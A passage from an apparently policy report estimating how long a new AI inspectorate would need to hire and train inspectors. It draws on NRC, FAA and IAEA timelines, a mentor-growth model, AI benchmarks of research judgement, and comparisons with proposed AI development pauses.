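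Pairing inspectors with specialists helps less than its supporters hope, because the specialists may disagree with each other. Some of the best evidence on how much they disagree comes from research on whether AI could make these judgements in their place.

### Whether AI could do some of the judging

If an AI system could judge technical work as well as an expert, an agency could train fewer specialists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures something close to this ability, using AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each motivating question, four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had a strong and clear preference, and a model's score is how often it picks the one they preferred.

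The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60 percent), where guessing would get 46. Another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77 percent of the time. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance, but it probably does fall short of a human researcher. Almost all the other models were statistically hard to tell from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so being good at other technical work doesn't seem to give a model this kind of judgement.

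Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69 percent right. That implies it got only about four of the 18 pairs right whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on those same-question pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. The researchers thought future models could close the gap.

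There are reasons to be cautious about this result. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used very little text to reason and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the model may have been able to do better. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have succeeded.

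Another benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (2026), supports the same conclusion, though. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that people in the same fields later published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers were working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who didn't know which work was by AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chances of success.

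The human results in *TASTE* matter as much for training as the AI ones. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent, counting only judgements they felt strongly confident about. Agreement was always measured against researchers outside the discussion, so people weren't simply giving way to their partners. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text. An agency that sends a single specialist to judge a developer's tests will therefore get an answer that depends heavily on whom it sends. It would do better to send two specialists, who write down their views separately and then argue them through before reporting.

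AI is more promising where experts have already written down what a good answer contains. The UK's AISI has models plan and explain scientific tasks, then automatically scores their answers against grading guidance written by experts. An inspectorate could similarly use AI to check thousands of test logs for missing runs or mismatched versions. A person would still need to check the results, because *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

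An inspectorate would also have to choose whose AI to use. The most capable models come from the companies it would be inspecting, so it could end up checking OpenAI's records with OpenAI's model. A rival's model would be processing the company's secrets, so the inspectorate would need to run it on computers the rival couldn't reach.

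## The three timelines compared, and an estimate for AI inspectors

None of the three agencies publishes a complete timeline, so the table below has gaps. A "rule" is a requirement or a fixed part of the agency's programme, an "average" is a measurement, and an "estimate" is someone's expectation or an inference from dates. All figures after time to hire are counted from the first day at work.

| Stage | NRC resident inspector | FAA aviation safety inspector | IAEA safeguards inspector |
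|---|---|---|---|
| Experience before hiring | Can be none beyond a suitable degree or its equivalent (rule) | Specialised aviation experience (rule); age 46 at hiring (average for all aviation safety staff) | A degree and five years of relevant work (rule) |
| Time to hire | 137 days in 2024 (average for all jobs) | No current figure | About 10 months for the 2025–26 intake (estimate from its dates) |
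| Initial courses | Four compulsory courses on the newer route, with no total length (rule) | 1 to 15 weeks (rule) | Six months (rule) |
| First supervised inspection | After a few weeks (estimate) | No figure | After about six months (estimate) |
| Limited qualification | 5.4 months (average, worked out from a pilot) | No such stage; managers approve one task at a time (rule) | No published stage |
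| Full qualification | Within 24 months (rule) | About 12 months (estimate, from one official's account of the goal) | 18 to 30 months (estimate) |

Only three of these figures are measured averages, and none of them is for the time to full qualification, which a legislator would most want to know.

### Where the time goes

At the NRC, practice after the basic level takes most of the time. If a resident took the full 24 months, hiring would account for 16 percent of the total, reaching the basic level for 19 percent, and the apprenticeship for 65 percent. Shortening the apprenticeship would therefore save more time than speeding up courses or hiring, but that depends on mentors and on what happens at the plant.

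The IAEA spends more of its time at the start, with about 16 months between the vacancy notice and the end of the course.

The FAA looks fastest, partly because its recruits had already learned much of what they needed at airlines and repair stations. Its 12 months may also cover less, because managers have had some discretion over which tasks an inspector must learn.

Training for similar jobs takes about as long. The American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's facility representatives, who oversee contractors at its nuclear sites, need a year or more to qualify fully. At the NRC, the inspectors who check that plants can account for their nuclear material can take more than two years to qualify. In 2021, the NRC Office of the Inspector General was concerned that the agency had few of these inspectors and no plan for quickly qualifying more in an emergency.

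### An estimate for one AI inspector

The estimate starts with the NRC because its figures are the most complete. From the day the agency identifies the need for an inspector, hiring takes 4.5 months and training for limited work takes another 5.4, for a total of about 10 months. Full qualification takes about 28.5 months from the same day if the inspector uses the full 24 months allowed after hiring.

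The NRC now hires faster. Kirk Foggie, a deputy division director in human resources, told the commissioners at a May 2026 briefing that the average time to hire was 53 days. That would cut the estimate to about 7 months for limited work and 26 for full qualification. But Foggie didn't say when the 53 days start and end, and the agency had hired only 59 permanent employees in almost 16 months. An agency filling a few priority posts can give each one a lot of attention, whereas a new AI inspectorate would be filling all its posts at once. The 2024 figure is therefore safer.

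The training half of the estimate could be too high. Slides for the NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2025) describe residents on the new route as "As capable at Basic qualification as traditional inspectors at Full qualification". If that were true, an AI agency could plan on 10 months instead of 28.5. But the slides quote the claim without naming a speaker or giving any test results, and the NRC still requires supervision when those residents process a violation. The claim justifies measuring how well people perform at the basic level, but not yet letting them work alone.

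The estimate could also be too low if the agency hires graduates. The NRC's apprenticeship for entry-level staff lasts 18 months, with three months of training and then three five-month placements in different parts of the NRC. It leads to a job but doesn't qualify them as inspectors. A graduate who completed it and then took the full 24 months allowed for resident inspectors would need three and a half years, though credit for the placements should shorten that.

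All of these figures come from an agency that already has procedures, courses and mentors. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Months to limited work | Months to full qualification |
|---|---|---|
| NRC hiring in 2024 | 10 | 28.5 |
| NRC hiring in 2026 | 7 | 26 |
| The agency needs six months to write procedures, and hires meanwhile | 11.5 | 30 |
| Recruits wait eight months for a clearance after a 45-day selection | 15 | 33.5 |
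| Hiring starts a year before the law takes effect (counted from that date) | Ready two months early | 16.5 |

The six months for procedures is a guess. The eight months for clearances is a rough figure for the slowest common kind, discussed below.

### When mentors limit the growth of a group

One inspector isn't an inspectorate. If every trainee needs a mentor, the number of people an agency can train depends on how many it has already trained, which gives a simple model:

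N(next) = N × (1 − a + k × p)

*N* is the number of qualified inspectors at the start of a training cycle. A share *a* of them leave during the cycle, each inspector mentors *k* trainees, and a share *p* of those trainees qualify. The model assumes that every qualified inspector mentors, that recruits are always available and that all trainees in a class start together.

As an illustration, an agency might start with ten inspectors and a two-year cycle, with a = 0.2, k = 2 and p = 0.9. Two of the ten leave and 18 of the 20 trainees qualify, so the agency has 26 inspectors after two years. A second cycle at the same rates brings the total to about 68 after four. Recruiting the first class adds 4.5 months at the beginning, but the agency can recruit later classes while earlier ones are still training.

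| Change to the example | Inspectors after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 68 |
| Only 70 percent of trainees qualify (p = 0.7) | 22 | 48 |
| Losses rise to 30 percent a cycle (a = 0.3) | 25 | 63 |
| One trainee per mentor (k = 1) | 17 | 29 |
| One trainee for every two mentors (k = 0.5) | 13 | 16 |
| One-year cycle, two trainees per mentor | 68 | 457 |
| One-year cycle, one trainee per mentor | 29 | 84 |

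The one-year rows keep a at 0.2 per cycle, which doubles the yearly losses.

The loss rate is the easiest input to check. The FAA had about 2,850 non-supervisory inspectors at the end of the 2025 fiscal year and expects to lose an average of 292 a year. That is about 10 percent a year, or 20 percent over two years, which matches the example. The NRC's loss rate is higher. It lost 510 permanent employees from a workforce of roughly 2,700 between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, and the same pace over two years would be about 28 percent. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, reports a net loss of about 500 staff in the two years to June 2026 and attributes most of it to voluntary retirement.

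The pass rate depends on whom the agency recruits. In the 1980s the FAA expected almost all its inspector trainees to pass, since they arrived with years of experience. Air traffic controllers are a pessimistic comparison, because many start with no experience of the work. According to the journalist Shepardson, more than 30 percent of controller trainees failed in 2024, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general opened an investigation. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports that the FAA's academy had a record 600 trainees at one time and too few qualified instructors. Crowding may contribute to failures, in which case raising k would lower p.

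Both of those inputs matter much less than k, the number of trainees per mentor. A k of 2 is much higher than the older agencies have managed. When the FAA tried to expand in the late 1980s, it needed to hire about 455 people a year into a force of about 2,100. Over two years, that is a little under one trainee for every two inspectors, and the academy couldn't keep up. In the k = 0.5 row, which is close to the FAA's ratio, ten inspectors become only 16 in four years.

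The early IAEA expanded its safeguards staff slightly faster, by about 17.5 percent a year between 1957 and 1979. At that rate, ten people would become 19 in four years.

A small new inspectorate could probably beat both, because it wouldn't yet have thousands of routine inspections to carry out. One trainee per mentor seems a reasonable planning figure. At that ratio, the inspectorate would have 17 inspectors after two years and 29 after four, so reaching 30, or six at each of five developers, would take about four years. But if a trainee takes up a fifth of a mentor's time, as in the earlier invented example, ten inspectors would do the work of eight while they teach.

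The 457 in the table is not a forecast, because reaching it would require the agency to recruit about 350 people in the fourth year. The agency would run out of candidates, money or things to inspect long before then, and the model would no longer apply. A shorter training cycle still helps, even when mentors take fewer people at a time. Training one person a year for two years demands as much of a mentor as training two people together over two years, but in the first case one trainee can start teaching after a year.

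The model's answer also stays at zero if N = 0, however good the trainees are, so an AI inspectorate has to get its first mentors some other way.

### What would shorten the estimate

The first mentors would most obviously come from the people who already assess AI developers. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo Research team at OpenAI have 12 members in total. If a government could borrow all 12, and each could teach two trainees at a time, the model would give 31 inspectors after two years. But borrowing all 12 would stop the assessments they are doing now.

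An agency would also need a way to qualify its founding inspectors, since there would be no board to examine them. The NRC offers two precedents. Its licence reviewers can qualify based on previous experience, after a branch chief reviews what they know and a division director approves. For reactor inspectors, the director of the NRC's oversight division can approve an alternative route by memo, provided that the memo explains how the route covers the same competencies. Either method would take weeks. However, the founding inspectors would teach the next class, so they might pass on any gaps in their own knowledge.

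Retired regulators could fill some of those gaps. About two-thirds of the 510 people who left the NRC retired, so roughly 340 of its former staff recently became available, though many of them were never inspectors. The NRC lets former inspectors whose qualification has lapsed inspect independently again after refresher training. An AI agency could hire a few retired regulators to teach interviewing, handling allegations and writing findings, which carry over with little change, while machine learning specialists teach the rest.

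Limiting what the first inspectors do would save more time than any of this. An agency that certifies people only to compare test logs with a released model needs to teach only that. The 10-month figure applies to someone who can do a resident's whole daily round, so a single narrow task should take less time to learn. The agency would then have to avoid using those inspectors for work they haven't learned, since the NRC's Region II office used inspectors that way for spent fuel.

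Remote inspection might let a small staff cover more. In testimony in March 2026, Mitch Behm, the Department of Transportation's deputy inspector general, said the FAA is so short of people that it sometimes inspects virtually conditions that an inspector would usually need to observe directly (Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026)). Behm presented this as a weakness, and it probably is one when the inspector is checking a worn aircraft part. Much of the evidence at an AI developer is already digital, so an inspector loses less by reading it remotely, though conversations with staff would suffer more.

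Training inspectors before a law passes would greatly shorten the public's wait for them, even though each inspector would need just as much training. The European Union left a year between the start of its rules for general-purpose models and the start of enforcement. On the NRC's figures, a year is just enough to hire people and prepare them for limited work, if hiring begins on the first day. A government could start even earlier by training people inside a body that already tests models by agreement, such as CAISI in the US, but it would risk paying for inspectors who may never get the legal powers they trained to use.

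### What would lengthen it

The NRC built its resident training by asking its best inspectors what they do. An AI agency would have no experienced inspectors to ask, so it would have to guess at the tasks, teach them to the first class and then revise the list. Some of that class would learn things that later turn out not to matter. The table's extra month and a half covers only the time to write a first version of the training. The lack of agreed standards for dangerous capabilities could delay full qualification in that area for much longer.

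Security clearances are a more predictable delay. An AI inspector who examines tests of biological weapons risk or cyberattacks would probably need one. At the NRC, the clearance process starts only after a candidate accepts an offer, so it adds to the wait. The NRC Office of the Inspector General couldn't have reliably measured how long the process takes, because the agency had recorded the date it sent the file to security for only 52 percent of recruits.

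Figures for the wider US government are better. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, needed roughly eight months in 2024 for the fastest 90 percent of initial top-secret cases. Lower clearances take less time. An agency could let recruits do unclassified training while they wait, so most of the delay would overlap with training. It could also require clearances only for inspectors who handle classified tests, or hire people who already hold one, though that would further shrink a small pool of candidates.

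Pay is harder to work around. The top salary on the General Schedule, the main US federal pay scale, was $195,200 in 2025. That December, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks from its models. The post was senior, so comparing the two salaries exaggerates the usual gap, but counting the shares could widen it again.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC more freedom over hiring, pay and bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, and GAO found that it hadn't used the other powers. Officials said they were waiting for a reorganisation to end and for a workforce planning tool, which was late. An AI agency with the same powers could easily lose two years in the same way.

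Some candidates also turn down job offers. The NRC recorded 161 who did so in fiscal year 2023, when it hired 281 people from outside. Staff could record salary as a reason, but half of the entries lacked useful notes, so the number who wanted more money is unknown. An AI agency should expect a higher refusal rate, because its candidates would have better-paid alternatives in the same line of work.

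Poaching would do more damage than refusals, because it removes mentors. If AI companies hired away enough inspectors to raise the loss to 40 percent a cycle, with one trainee per mentor, ten inspectors would become 15 after two years and about 23, rather than 29, after four. To retain inspectors, the FAA pays $25,000 to some recruits who agree to stay three years. If a similar contract for AI inspectors ran from the first day at work, someone who needed the full 24 months to train would be committed to only about a year of fully qualified work. A five-year contract would raise that to about three years, but fewer people would sign.

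### The estimate beside proposed pauses

Proposed pauses and slowdowns in AI development vary widely in length. The table compares four proposals with how far an inspectorate could get if it started from nothing on the first day.

| Proposal | Date | Length | What the inspectorate would have by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | At least six months | Recruits a few weeks into training |
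| Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* | March 2023 | Indefinite | As many inspectors as it needed |
| *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues | October 2024 | 20 years | A mature workforce, with some of the first class retired |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Depends on how long that takes |

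The 2023 letter called for labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to use the time to speed up work on new regulators and an auditing system. Six months would have been enough to begin that work, but not to produce a single basic-level inspector, even at the NRC's 2026 hiring speed. The UK, which hired people who were already experts, published its first test results 13 months after announcing its taskforce.

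A one-year pause would give a new agency some people doing limited work. A pause of two and a half years would give it a first class of fully qualified inspectors. With one trainee per mentor, it would need about four and a half years to reach 30 inspectors, counting the first round of hiring. None of the four proposals falls in that range. Those with fixed lengths are either too short for the inspectorate to matter or long enough for almost any training plan.

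A six-month pause could still serve its supporters' other aims, such as giving researchers time to agree on safety protocols. It might also make recruitment easier, because some people who train models would have less to do and might take a government job.

But a verifiable pause, which the 2023 letter called for, needs inspectors from the first week as well as at the end. Borrowed evaluators or inspectors with limited qualifications could learn fairly quickly to check whether a large training run is under way, because the task is narrow, but they would need the companies or the law to give them access. An agency that identified the need in December 2026 would have its first such inspectors around October 2027, and its first fully qualified ones by about spring 2029.
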